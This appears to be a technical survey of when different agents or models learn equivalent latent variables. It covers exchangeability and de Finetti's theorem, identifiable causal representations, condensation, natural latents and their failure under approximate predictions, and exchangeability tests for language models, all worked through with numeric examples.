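*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo et al., 2025) places both kinds of latent in one model. As before, all the rows from one environment share parameters such as θ and ψ. Each row can also have its own hidden sources, which may influence its causal variables, and the causal variables produce the observations. In causal discovery, researchers observe the causal variables and look for the relations between them. In representation learning, they try to recover a row's hidden variables from observations such as the pixels of an image.

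Reizinger, Guo and colleagues show that causal discovery with two variables requires only one of the two latents to vary. If the fever rate varies between hospitals but all doctors diagnose 70% of patients with a fever, the last two probabilities in the table become 0.92 and 0.83. If the fever rate is always 0.5 and only the doctors differ, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.87. Both cases reveal the causal direction in principle, but detecting it in the second would take far more hospitals.

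Variation between environments can also reveal the hidden sources of a single row. Suppose two independent sources, S₁ and S₂, both have a standard normal distribution, and an agent observes

O₁ = (S₁ + S₂)/√2 and O₂ = (S₁ − S₂)/√2.

These observations are independent and have a standard normal distribution. The agent could therefore take O₁ and O₂ to be the sources, and no amount of data from this environment would prove it wrong. Suppose that in a second environment the variance of S₁ is 4. The observations then have a correlation of 0.6, so they cannot be independent sources in both environments. Only the original sources, possibly rescaled or reordered, are independent in both.

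This is a simple case of *independent component analysis*, the task of separating observations into independent sources. Time-contrastive learning is a method for doing this with nonlinear mixtures. For d sources, it needs at least d + 1 environments, and the sources' distributions must differ across them in sufficiently varied ways. Reizinger and colleagues show that this requirement is not met if the sources have the same distribution in every environment. They also prove a matching result for sources that stay the same while the process that turns them into observations varies. With brain scans, varying the sources corresponds to scanning patients with different conditions, and varying the process corresponds to examining one patient's condition with several diagnostic methods.

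The hidden variables may also influence each other. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover both these variables and the causal graph between them. Reizinger and colleagues show that, under further technical assumptions, one set of interventions can identify both the causal variables and their sources. For ten causal variables, 11 interventions would be enough, compared with 21 if researchers solved the two problems separately.

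These results concern latents within a row, and unlike Kruskal's theorem, they usually determine the latents' values in each row. In Alice's example, each trait depends partly on chance as well as on the animal's class, so even a perfect model leaves some animals' classes uncertain. Independent component analysis usually assumes that the observations are a fixed, invertible function of the sources, so an agent that knows this function can calculate the sources of every row exactly. Two agents who satisfy the assumptions will therefore have equivalent sources, although each may put each source on its own nonlinear scale. Random noise in the observations would make the sources of individual rows uncertain again.

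This stronger conclusion requires both agents to model the data in a similar way. In the natural latent theorem, Bob's latent can take any form as long as it mediates between the observables. Here, Bob must also assume independent sources and an invertible mixing function. Exchangeability within environments does not imply either assumption, and Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that identifiability usually requires assumptions beyond exchangeability. They also note that most work in this field assumes infinitely many samples and gives little practical guidance on how much the environments must differ.

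### Learning the mixing measure from data

With finite data, two agents may make nearly the same predictions but have quite different beliefs about the latents. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (Nguyen and Wei, 2026) reviews what statisticians know about estimating a mixing measure, which is the distribution of a latent across a population, such as ability among all the people who take an exam or fever rate among all the hospitals in a country. Agents that learn this measure get equality in law, but they do not learn the ability of a particular person.

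Nguyen and Wei compare two mixing measures using the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far one must move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. Suppose half the hospitals have a fever rate of 0.2 and half have 0.8. An estimate that puts half its weight on 0.21 and half on 0.79 is 0.01 away in Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence would be infinite, because the estimate gives no weight to the true rates.

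If two mixing measures are close in this sense, their predictions are usually close too. The reverse is harder to guarantee, and Nguyen and Wei call results that guarantee it *inverse bounds*. They show how to use an inverse bound to limit the error in an agent's mixing measure, given the error in its predictions.

Convergence to the limit can be very slow. Suppose each person has a hidden value, and an agent observes it once with normally distributed noise. After observing n people, good methods estimate the distribution of observations with an error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. But the error in the mixing measure, the distribution of hidden values, shrinks only like 1/√(log n), and no method can do better in general. Halving that error requires raising the number of people to the fourth power, such as from a thousand to a trillion. This is because noise blurs the fine details of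 the mixing measure, so mixing measures with very different details can produce almost the same data.

Statisticians can do much better when the latent has finitely many values, and most of the recent progress Nguyen and Wei report is for such models.

The number of observations per group matters as well as the number of groups. A single hospital reveals only its own fever rate, however many patients it has, so an agent needs many hospitals to learn how the rates are distributed. But if each hospital supplies only a few patients, even infinitely many hospitals may not be enough. For example, the two agents who agreed about any three patients but not about four have mixing measures about 0.26 apart in Wasserstein distance, measured as the average distance moved. No number of hospitals with three patients each would let them determine which of them was right, but enough hospitals with four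 patients each would.

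## Condensation: comparing models that have many latents

The natural latent theorem of Wentworth and Lorell compares one latent in Alice's model with one in Bob's. But data often form nested groups. For example, patients belong to hospitals and hospitals to regions, and a good model has latents at each level. A single latent that made all the patients' records independent would have to combine what a region's hospitals share with what is specific to each hospital, and no one record could determine all of that.

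In 2025, Sam Eisenstat published *condensation*, a theory for comparing whole systems of latents. In a 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat presented it as a step towards explaining why different neural networks learn representations that correspond to some degree to each other and to human concepts.

### One latent for each set of observables

Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations, a clerk who is asked about both subjects fetches the explanation twice. A separate notebook on differential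 equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this repetition. Putting everything into one notebook would also avoid it, but the clerk would have to fetch all the text to answer any question.

In the mathematical version, the observables X₁, …, Xₙ are the answers and the latents are the notebooks. There is one latent Y_A for each non-empty set A of observables. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) calls A the latent's *scope*. Three observables give seven latents, but in most models some of these are empty. A latent is *above* another if its scope contains the other's. Each observable must be a function of the latents whose scopes include it, so that the notebooks fetched for a question are enough to answer it.

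The score for a set B of observables is

S(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents above Y_A),

where the sum runs over every scope A that overlaps B. Each latent adds only the information that the latents above it do not already supply, because the clerk will have fetched those too. Together, the latents in the sum determine the observables in B, so S(B) is never less than the entropy of those observables. A model is a *perfect condensation* if the two are equal for every B.

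### Thirty-six points on a map

Suppose a map shows 36 points in four clusters, which form two pairs. The clusters in each pair lie fairly close together. All four clusters have the same shape, which may be round or stretched along either diagonal. Each point is independent of the others given its cluster's centre and shape.

A simplified version without the shapes gives exact numbers. Divide the map into 16 large squares, each large square into 16 medium ones, and each medium square into 16 small ones. A computer picks a random large square for each group, a medium square within it for each cluster, and a small square within that for each of the cluster's nine points. Each choice contains 4 bits. One point therefore contains 12 bits, the nine points of a cluster contain 4 + 4 + 36 = 44 bits, and all 36 points contain 168 bits. Four models of these data have the following scores:

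| Points asked about | Entropy | Separate points | Autoregressive | Single vector | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 12 | 12 | 12 | 168 | 12 |
| Last point | 12 | 12 | 168 | 168 | 12 |
| Last cluster | 44 | 108 | 168 | 168 | 44 |
| All 36 points | 168 | 432 | 168 | 168 | 168 |

The model with separate points stores each point on its own, so it repeats the cluster's and group's squares every time.

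An *autoregressive* model generates the points one at a time, and each may depend on all the earlier ones, as words do in most language models. Its first latent contributes to all 36 points, its second to the last 35, and so on. The last point depends on every latent, so answering a question about it takes 168 bits. The model predicts correctly and scores perfectly on any opening stretch of the sequence, but it organises the information poorly.

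A model that turns a single random vector into all 36 points, as some image generators turn a vector into a picture, has only one latent. At best it scores 168 on every question.

The hierarchical model has a latent for each group's large square, each cluster's medium square and each point's small square. Their scopes contain 18, 9 and 1 points respectively, and the model is a perfect condensation.

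The original example, with centres and shapes, allows a good score, but not a perfect one. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that the excess of the score over the entropy is the sum of two non-negative parts. One is the uncertainty about the fetched latents given the observables in B. The other is any dependence between latents that the latents above them do not explain. In the example, one point locates its cluster's centre only roughly and reveals hardly anything about the shape. Since there are three possible shapes, uncertainty about the shape alone can add almost log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the score for a single point. More points reduce the uncertainty about both the centre and the shape.

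### The latent of an exchangeable cluster

The points within a cluster are exchangeable. If a cluster had infinitely many points, its de Finetti latent would be the distribution they come from, which the centre and shape describe. The map as a whole is partially exchangeable, and the theorem for that case captures the relations between the four clusters' distributions only through the mixing measure. Condensation divides these relations into further latents. The group centre explains why two clusters lie close together, and the common shape explains why all four look alike.

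But exchangeability does not by itself guarantee a good score. Demski's essay *Condensation and relevance* gives the bias of a coin as the one latent that condensation identifies for a series of flips. The score favours such a latent only when a question covers enough flips. In the example of the clinic's fever records, if the season is a latent for all patients, a question about one patient takes 1 bit for the season and 0.72 for the fever, although the record itself contains only 1 bit. For ten patients, this model takes 8.22 bits, close to the entropy of 8.15, while storing the records separately takes 10. The season model takes fewer bits than separate storage only for questions about four or more patients.

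The remedy, as for natural latents, is to use batches of patients as the observables. With ten patients per batch, the score with the season as a latent is at most 0.065 bits too high.

### When two systems of latents correspond

Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect if and only if it meets two conditions. Each observable must determine, on its own, every latent that contributes to it. And each latent, given the latents above it, must be independent of all the others except those below it.

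Suppose Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables. Then for every scope A, Alice's latents at and above A, taken together, are a function of Bob's latents at and above A, and vice versa.

This follows from repeating the argument that a mediator determines every redundant latent. For three points in one cluster, point 1 alone determines Alice's latents that contribute to all three, and so does point 2 alone. Bob's latents for each point determine that point. His latents for point 1 and his latents for point 2 are independent given the latents they share, so the shared latents must determine those latents of Alice's. Repeating the step with point 3 leaves only the latents of Bob's that contribute to all three points.

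The theorem compares all the latents at and above a scope, because individual latents need not match. Suppose Alice's latent for a point records its small square relative to the cluster's medium square, while Bob's records the point's position on the whole map. Bob's latent contains 12 bits and Alice's only 4, so hers cannot determine his. Both models are still perfect, because each latent adds 4 bits to what the latents above it supply. Combined with her latents for the medium and large squares, Alice's latent does determine Bob's.

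### What imperfect scores leave uncertain

In the approximate case, errors accumulate with each step of the argument. Suppose each of m observables leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latents at and above their common scope, and each pair of collections in Bob's model is independent to within δ bits. Bob's corresponding latents then leave at most

mε + (m − 1)δ

bits of uncertainty about Alice's. For a cluster of nine points, that is 9ε + 8δ.

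Using only two of the nine points lowers the bound to 2ε + δ. But the bound then applies to all of Bob's latents that contribute to those two points, including any that do not contribute to the rest of the cluster. Eisenstat's general theorem allows this kind of choice, so one can compare one of Alice's latents with a slightly larger set of Bob's to include information that has leaked into neighbouring latents.

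Eisenstat's 2026 essay *Research directions in condensation* sets out conditions under which the general theorem gives useful bounds. In an *almost perfect condensation*, the number of latents is limited, any large enough part of a latent's scope nearly determines it, and the latents have approximately the independences described above. How closely two such models must correspond depends on whether their latents are also *well separated*, meaning that they contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables:

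| Which models are well separated | How their latents correspond |
|---|---|
| Both | One to one |
| Only one | Each of its latents corresponds to a group of the other's |
| Neither | A few latents in either model determine each latent in the other |

Eisenstat describes these results informally, without giving a full statement or proof, and would like to know how widely they apply.

One example uses dice drawn from a bag of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice. If every die contributes to many observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, the biases of the dice form an almost perfect condensation. A single sum reveals little about either die, but almost perfect condensation requires only that many sums together determine each bias, so it is a weaker requirement than a low score for every question. *Relating almost perfect condensation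 conditions* proves that low scores imply the conditions on reconstruction and independence, while the converse needs a stronger condition on reconstruction.

Eisenstat calls the dice a simple example and would like less artificial ones, but pictures are harder. Suppose one latent describes the rough shape of a tree and another describes one of its branches. A sample of pixels that misses the branch may leave the tree's shape uncertain. One could require a sample too large to miss the branch. But the definition uses the same threshold to decide whether two latents are well separated, and the tree and the branch might then fail that test. The difficulty disappears if trees are much larger than branches, but many scenes have features of every size in between.

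Random walks also show why two models' latents may not match one to one. Suppose a walker tosses a coin at each of 1,000 steps to decide whether to go left or right. Alice summarises the walk by cutting it at step 500 and recording the walker's position there, then does the same at steps 250 and 750, and so on, halving the intervals each time. Bob does the same but makes his first cut at step 450. Both models have exactly the right independences, because given the walker's position at a cut, earlier positions are independent of later ones. None of Alice's latents need equal Bob's first one, but the walker's positions at a few of her cuts near step 450 determine it fairly well.

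### From condensations to natural latents and back

One condensation contains many natural latents of a weak kind. For any set of observables, all the latents that contribute to at least two of them together form such a natural latent. The observables are approximately independent given these latents, because each remaining latent affects at most one observable in the set. These latents can also be approximately recovered when any single observable is missing. For the 18 points in one of the map's groups, they are the large square and the two medium squares, and any 17 of the points determine all three.

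This collection is not fully a natural latent, because one point alone does not reveal the other cluster's medium square. The latents that contribute to every observable in a set are approximately natural for that set if they contain nearly everything that any two of the observables share. The large and medium squares meet this condition for the nine points of one cluster. The large square alone meets it for two points from different clusters in the same group, but not for all 18 points, because points in the same cluster also share a medium square.

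Conversely, a natural latent over some observables can be converted into a condensation by having it contribute to all of them and storing each observable as a latent of its own. The resulting score is at most ε_med + ε_red bits too high for any question. If two agents have exact natural latents and both make this conversion, the condensation theorem implies that their natural latents determine each other. Agreement between exact natural latents is therefore a special case of agreement between condensations.

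The single-latent theorem requires less of Bob's model, though, because his latent only has to mediate. Even with many latents, the argument in one direction uses only the redundancy of Alice's latents and the independences between Bob's. Alice's latents can therefore be functions of Bob's even if his model carries extra information that worsens its score.

### Demski's assessment

Demski had long wanted a general theory of data structures and considers condensation the first real progress towards one. Ordinary information theory scores descriptions only by their length, and the shortest description of a file may be an unintelligible jumble, so condensation also scores how well a description is organised. Demski suggests treating a neural network's internal activations as the observables and condensing them into features that people can interpret, or designing new kinds of models that resemble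 condensations.

An algorithm can compress data almost to the limit set by information theory, but some data have no condensation that is close to perfect. Demski attributes this to dependence that appears only when several variables are considered together. Suppose a hall light has a switch at each end and is on when the two switches are in different positions. There are three facts here: the position of each switch and whether the light is on. If the switches are set at random, any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. No informative latent could be recovered from each of two facts on its own, so a perfect condensation would need three independent latents with a total of 3 bits, but the three facts together contain only 2 bits.

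Alice could use the two switches as latents, with both contributing to the light. Her score would then be 1 bit too high for the question about the light alone. Bob could use the light and the first switch as latents, with both contributing to the second switch, and his score would be 1 bit too high for the question about the second switch alone. Their models do equally well overall, but only Alice's has a latent shared by the first switch and the light.

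Replacing entropies with the lengths of actual strings also creates a problem for condensation. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a long random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. Each bit contains about 0.88 bits of information, so 1,000 of them compress to about 881 bits. But if each bit is given its own string, each string needs at least one symbol, for a total of at least 1,000, so recording the 70% rate saves nothing. The notes suggest letting the top string define a probability distribution over the other strings and scoring those strings by their probabilities, an approach they credit to Eisenstat.

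Demski also doubts that condensation is a good model of thinking. It ignores how much computation is needed, and the rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. If clerks could choose which notebooks to fetch and storage didn't count, they would minimize retrieval by storing a separate compressed answer to each question, with no shared concepts. Counting storage as well as retrieval might bring shared concepts back, but Demski does not work out that theory.

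Eisenstat calls the variables that the two models share "given" rather than "observable". Demski explains that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme, and that the given variables may be concepts an agent acquired earlier. Two agents must therefore share some concepts before the theorem can show that they share others.

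## Where the guarantee of equivalence fails

The theorems on natural latents and condensation assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables they share. Wentworth and Lorell describe their results as "robust to approximation error in the natural latent conditions", but this covers only errors in mediation and redundancy, not differences between Alice's and Bob's predictions. Two minds that learned from finite data will hardly ever agree exactly.

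### Nearly equal predictions

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two computer files, each a million bits long. Alice and Bob both think that the bits are normally independent coin tosses, but that the second file is occasionally a copy of the first. Alice gives copying a probability of one in 100,000, and Bob gives it one in 100 million. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.00001. If either is right, the other's log loss is higher by less than 0.0001 bits on average.

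Alice's latent is the content of the copied file, or "none" if nobody copied it. The two files are independent given this latent, so it mediates exactly. It is also very nearly redundant, because anyone who has read one file knows what the copied content would be and is uncertain only about whether copying took place, which amounts to 0.00018 bits. Bob uses a constant as his latent because copying is so rare. In his model the two files share only 0.01 bits of information, so a constant mediates to within 0.01 bits.

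If Alice and Bob made identical predictions, Bob's latent could leave at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.00018, or about 0.0104 bits, of uncertainty about Alice's. Under Alice's probabilities, it leaves 10 bits, about a thousand times as much. She gives copying only a one-in-100,000 chance, but it would put a million bits into her latent, so it contributes 10 bits to the entropy. Researchers call this the *tiny mixtures* problem, because one part of an agent's probability distribution has a tiny weight but contains a lot of information.

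The theorem allows for some disagreement. If Bob's latent mediates exactly in his model, the bound on the uncertainty about Alice's latent grows only by the KL divergence from her predictions to his. The guarantee fails for the files because there is a small mediation error as well as a small disagreement. Bob assigns copying a probability low enough to make the mediation error negligible in his model, but not low enough to make his predictions much worse than Alice's.

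A small disagreement can also grow as the agents learn. Suppose Alice and Bob read the whole first file and then the first 20 bits of the second, all of which match the first file. Unrelated files would match this well about once in a million times. Alice now gives copying a probability of 0.91, while Bob gives it 0.01. Such divergence matters for one possible use of the theorem in AI safety. If a human and an AI made the same predictions, the AI could examine new data and the human could work out the value of a human concept from the AI's latent, without seeing the data. But their predictions would have to stay equal while the AI learned, and a close match at the start does not ensure that.

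Alice and Bob disagree about something observable, so they could in principle settle the matter by collecting pairs of files and counting the copies. Among 300,000 pairs, they would find at least one copy with probability 0.95 if Alice is right, and almost certainly none if Bob is right. But the more information an event would carry, the rarer it can be and still make the guarantee fail. If the files were a billion bits long, a one-in-100-million chance of copying would put the same 10 bits into Alice's latent, and the experiment would need a thousand times as many pairs.

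### Programs instead of probabilities

Another reply avoids averaging over possible events. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a picture on the menu to check, then serves what the customer expected. The customer and bartender are both *Solomonoff inductors*, ideal reasoners who use Solomonoff's universal prior and so prefer short programs that reproduce their data. The puzzle is how two examples were enough for them to agree on a category.

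The observables in this version are particular strings of bits, x₁, …, xₙ, such as detailed records of n drinks. An agent describes them with one shared string Λ and a separate string φᵢ for each drink, so that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can produce xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ. The two conditions become statements about length:

- Λ *mediates* if the length of Λ plus all the φᵢ is close to the shortest possible for the whole set of drinks.
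- Λ is *redundant* if, for each drink separately, there is some φᵢ such that the length of Λ plus φᵢ is close to the shortest possible for that drink alone.

If one agent's shared string meets the mediation condition and another's meets the redundancy condition, a short program can compute the redundant string from the mediating one. The program's length depends on the errors in the two conditions and on terms that grow only logarithmically. If both strings meet both conditions, short programs can compute each string from the other.

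If Alice and Bob apply this method to the two files and the files turn out to be identical, both agents will store the million bits once, in the shared string, however unlikely they had thought copying was. Their probabilities for copying differed by a factor of 1,000, which corresponds to about 10 bits of program length. In general, the difference between two agents' priors, measured in bits, adds to the error. Ten bits is a small error for a million-bit latent, but in the probabilistic version Alice's latent contained only ten bits on average.

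When there are several kinds of drink, the customer and the bartender look for a way to sort them so that drinks in the same category have a natural latent and drinks in different categories share no information. At most one such sorting exists, because two drinks belong in the same category exactly when their records share information. To make a new drink, the bartender combines the category's shared string with fresh random detail. The customer's string for that category is nearly equivalent to the bartender's, so the result is the kind of drink the customer had in mind.

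This solution requires agents to agree on data instead of predictions. The customer and the bartender have exactly the same strings and have already divided the world into the same individual drinks, which the essay calls its "most egregious simplification". They also use the same Turing machine and may rely only on background knowledge that they expect each other to have. The natural latents are not guaranteed to exist, and real categories of drink usually have something in common. No algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every string, so real agents could only approximate the method.

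### Small probabilities in neural networks

Neural networks can also make almost the same predictions with very different internal variables. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a family of models that includes many classifiers and language models. Each model turns an input into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, and the probability of each output depends on how well this list matches the output's own list. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and the inputs and outputs are varied enough, their representations are the same up to a linear transformation.

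Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar representations. They can therefore fit the data almost perfectly and still represent it differently. In the paper's experiments, this happened with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small labelled images.

Suppose two classifiers are both almost certain that a picture shows a cat. The first gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, and the second swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence between their predictions is only 0.00001 bits, but the picture's representation matches "dog" much better than "truck" in the first classifier, and the reverse is true in the second.

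Nielsen and colleagues also define another distance between models, which compares the logarithms of probabilities so that very small probabilities count too. Models that are close under this distance do have similar representations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. Unlike the natural latent theorem, this distance gives a guarantee for models that agree only approximately, but both models must belong to the same family.

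### A withdrawn proof about random latents

A latent that meets the conditions of the natural latent theorem is a *deterministic* natural latent. A *stochastic* natural latent also mediates but needs only the weaker form of redundancy, in which each observable adds almost nothing to what the other reveals about the latent. It can therefore include random noise, such as a private coin toss.

Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data than deterministic ones, because one only has to find three variables each of which mediates between the other two. It would therefore be useful to know that a deterministic natural latent always exists nearby. One does exist in the exact case, because the observations form separate blocks, like those of the patients' files, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic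 Natural Latent)* announced a proof for the approximate case, with errors of comparable size.

The proof began with *resampling*, which replaces the latent Λ with a new value Λ′ drawn from P(Λ | X₂). Because the draw uses only X₂, the other observable, X₁, adds no information about Λ′ once X₂ is known. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* argued that X₂ would also add little once X₁ is known. If both redundancy errors were at most ε before resampling, the remaining error would be at most 9ε afterwards.

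The argument first shrank the problem. Replacing the latent with a blank most of the time multiplies all the errors by the same small factor, so it seemed enough to prove the bound for tiny errors. For tiny errors, the argument then replaced the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q with the approximation

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²,

in natural logarithms. The sum is a squared distance, so ordinary geometry applies. Resampling involves three steps of length at most √(ε/2), which make a path of length at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that is 9ε.

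Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw. The approximation requires the ratio of P(x) to Q(x) to be close to 1, but the blanks shrink both probabilities by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged. If P gives a rare value 100 times the probability that Q does, the true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximation, however rare the value becomes. If the ratio is a million, the true divergence is 6.4 times the approximation.

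Gillen and Harwood also found counterexamples to the resampling claim itself, including some in which the new error exceeds any fixed multiple of the old ones. In a simple case with two alarms, both sound with probability c, only the second sounds with probability c, and otherwise both are silent. The latent is whether the first alarm sounds. It mediates exactly, the first alarm determines it, and the second leaves 2c bits of uncertainty about it.

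Resampling from the second alarm means tossing a fair coin whenever that alarm sounds and using the result to set the new latent. When only the second alarm sounds, the new latent is "yes" half the time, even though "yes" is almost impossible given only that the first alarm was silent. The new error is about 10 times the old one if c is one in a trillion, and about 20 times if c is one in a trillion trillion. The original claim assumed that no combination is impossible, but giving the impossible ones a tiny probability hardly changes these numbers. The alarms are a counterexample only to the resampling step, since their original latent is already an approximate deterministic natural latent.

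After checking the counterexamples, Wentworth and Lorell thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. In October 2025, Lorell proved that resampling works if one measures errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that never exceeds 1 bit. The new errors are then at most five times the sum of the old ones. But this result did not restore the theorem about entropy and KL divergence.

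Lorell published a proof of that theorem in August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. It is in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the observables such that every latent Λ satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)].

The left side is the sum of Γ's errors as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the sum of Λ's errors as a stochastic one. The constant C is the same for all distributions. Lorell's first proof had C = 1,771, and further computer-checked proofs reduced it to 96. Another result shows that C cannot be less than 1.948. There is now also a version for any number of observables.

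The claim withdrawn in 2025 is therefore true with a worse constant, and its usefulness depends on the size of that constant. With C = 96, a stochastic natural latent whose errors total 0.01 bits guarantees only that a deterministic one exists with errors totaling at most 0.96 bits. The increase in error can be much smaller in particular cases. For two long batches of coin flips, the exact bias has stochastic errors totaling 1 bit, and the best rounded bias has deterministic errors totaling 1.47 bits. The proof gives no practical method for finding Γ, and Lorell describes the proof as unfit for presentation in prose.

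Some stochastic latents have no deterministic counterpart that mediates at least as well and has only slightly larger redundancy errors. The shelter's first two traits agree with probability 0.8. A latent that reveals the first trait with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank, for example, explains 1% of the 0.28 bits that the traits share, and its redundancy errors total 0.007 bits. A deterministic latent is a function of the traits, so it cannot be a similar compromise between revealing a trait and revealing nothing. It must be nonconstant to explain anything, and its redundancy errors then total at least 0.72 bits, a hundred times as much.

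### Agents who saw different data

So far, Alice and Bob have had the same table, or at least the same predictions about it. Now suppose both have the clinic's records of fevers and coughs, but only Alice has a second table with blood tests. From it she has learned that the infection comes in two strains, which cause the same symptoms. Bob has never seen a blood test and has no latent for the strain.

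The natural latent theorem still applies to the symptoms. But the strain makes no difference to them, so Bob's latent need not contain any information about the strain. If Alice tells him that a patient has the second strain with probability 0.9, he has no variable to update.

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem does not solve this problem, because it concerns an event that both people can already describe. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities and each knows the other's current probability for an event, knows that the other knows, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal. A suitably weakened version suggests that people with slightly different starting points should end up close together. But an honest report of Alice's probabilities would not be enough to give Bob the concept of a strain. She would first have to teach it to him, perhaps by showing him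 blood tests from patients of each kind.

Defenders of the natural latents model suggest that agents are most likely to share latents that apply to large parts of the world, such as what all cats have in common. This gives some reason to expect agreement on common concepts, but less reason to expect agreement on the concepts that matter most to a particular agent, such as a mouse's concept of the one cat in its house.

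Different data can also limit what two agents know about a latent that both of them have. In *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, Alice and Bob watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. Each agent's *remainder* is the information about the latent that the other camera would add to their own. For any latent and any distribution, the chain rule for mutual information gives

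I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The two remainders therefore add up to the information that the latent contains beyond what the cameras share, plus whatever shared information it fails to explain. If the two feeds are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, and the latent explains everything they share, then the smallest possible remainder is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for each agent:

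| Correlation between the feeds | Information they share, in bits | Smallest remainder for each agent, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 |

The remainder rises towards half a bit as the feeds become more alike, and falls to zero only when they are identical. Leaving a little of the shared information unexplained can make the remainder much smaller. At a correlation of 0.8, a latent that leaves 0.05 bits unexplained can have a remainder of 0.26 bits instead of 0.42, but no latent brings both the remainder and the unexplained information below 0.16 bits.

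The essay concludes that two observers with different views never have exactly the same concept. This seems too strong in general, since the essay's exact results are for normally distributed feeds. A latent such as whether there is an elephant in the room has only a few well-separated values, so both observers may be able to determine it almost perfectly.

Models trained on different data can still learn the same latents. Ziyin and Chuang prove this for deep linear networks, simplified neural networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add the results. Two such networks can differ in width, depth and training data and still learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof assumes stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps on randomly chosen examples. Most of the best-fitting solutions do not match in this way,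 so the agreement comes from the training method. The proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can fail.

### What an agent can compute

De Finetti's theorem implies that an agent with exchangeable beliefs has a mixing measure, but it does not supply a program for finding it. *Computable de Finetti measures*, by Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy, supplies one. A distribution is *computable* if a program can calculate its probabilities, in a suitable sense, to any desired precision. Freer and Roy prove that an exchangeable sequence of real numbers has a computable distribution if and only if its mixing measure is computable, and that a single procedure converts one into the other.

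For yes-or-no observations, the mixing measure is computable exactly when one program can compute all its moments, which are the agent's probabilities for runs of ones. As a result, if Bob's program simulates a Pólya urn and updates the number of balls after each draw, an automatic procedure can rewrite it as a program that picks a bias once and then repeatedly tosses a coin with that bias. Bob can therefore calculate Alice's distribution over the bias even though his own model starts with an urn.

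This result concerns the distribution of the latent, and determining the latent's value in a particular run still requires infinitely many observations. The result also covers only approximations of that distribution. A program may be unable to find the exact weight that the mixing measure gives to a single value, such as a bias of exactly one half, because no finite list of predictions can distinguish one half from every number near it.

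Latents within a row can be harder to compute. *Algorithmic Barriers to Representing Conditional Independence* (Ackerman, Avigad and colleagues, 2019) considers random networks in which the members' names carry no information, such as a record of who knows whom in a large crowd. By the Aldous–Hoover theorem, each person has a latent, and given everyone's latents, acquaintances between different pairs of people are independent. A function called a *graphon* takes two people's latents and gives the probability that they know each other.

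Ackerman and colleagues prove that a program can generate some exchangeable networks at random even though no program can compute their graphons. These networks have a conditional independence structure that no program can represent. An agent could therefore predict such a network correctly without being able to use the latents that explain it. The proof establishes only that such networks exist, and many familiar network models have graphons that are easy to compute. Still, for real agents, good predictions of a network do not guarantee usable row latents, whereas good predictions of an exchangeable sequence do guarantee a computable mixing measure.

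A computable translation may still take too long. Suppose two files contain the same very large number, the product of two primes, and are otherwise unrelated. Bob's latent is the number, and Alice's is its pair of prime factors. Both are exact natural latents, and each is a function of the other. Multiplying Alice's primes gives Bob's number, but getting her primes from his number requires factoring it, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer if the primes are large enough. The Solomonoff version also treats these latents as equivalent, because a program that tries every possible factor is only a few lines long.

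## Whether trained models behave as the theorems assume

De Finetti's theorem applies only to agents whose predictions are exchangeable, and the design of ordinary language models does not guarantee this. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it, and in most texts the order of the words matters. When the text is a list of coin tosses, the model's predictions will be exchangeable only if training made them so.

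### Testing for exchangeability

An agent that predicts one observation at a time has exchangeable beliefs exactly when two conditions hold after every possible past. Its predictions must not depend on the order of the past observations, and it must give the next two observations the same probability in either order. The first condition does not guarantee the second. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, then 0.9 after a head and 0.3 after a tail. These predictions cannot violate the first condition, because a single past toss has only one order, but they give heads-tails a probability of 0.05 and tails-heads 0.15.

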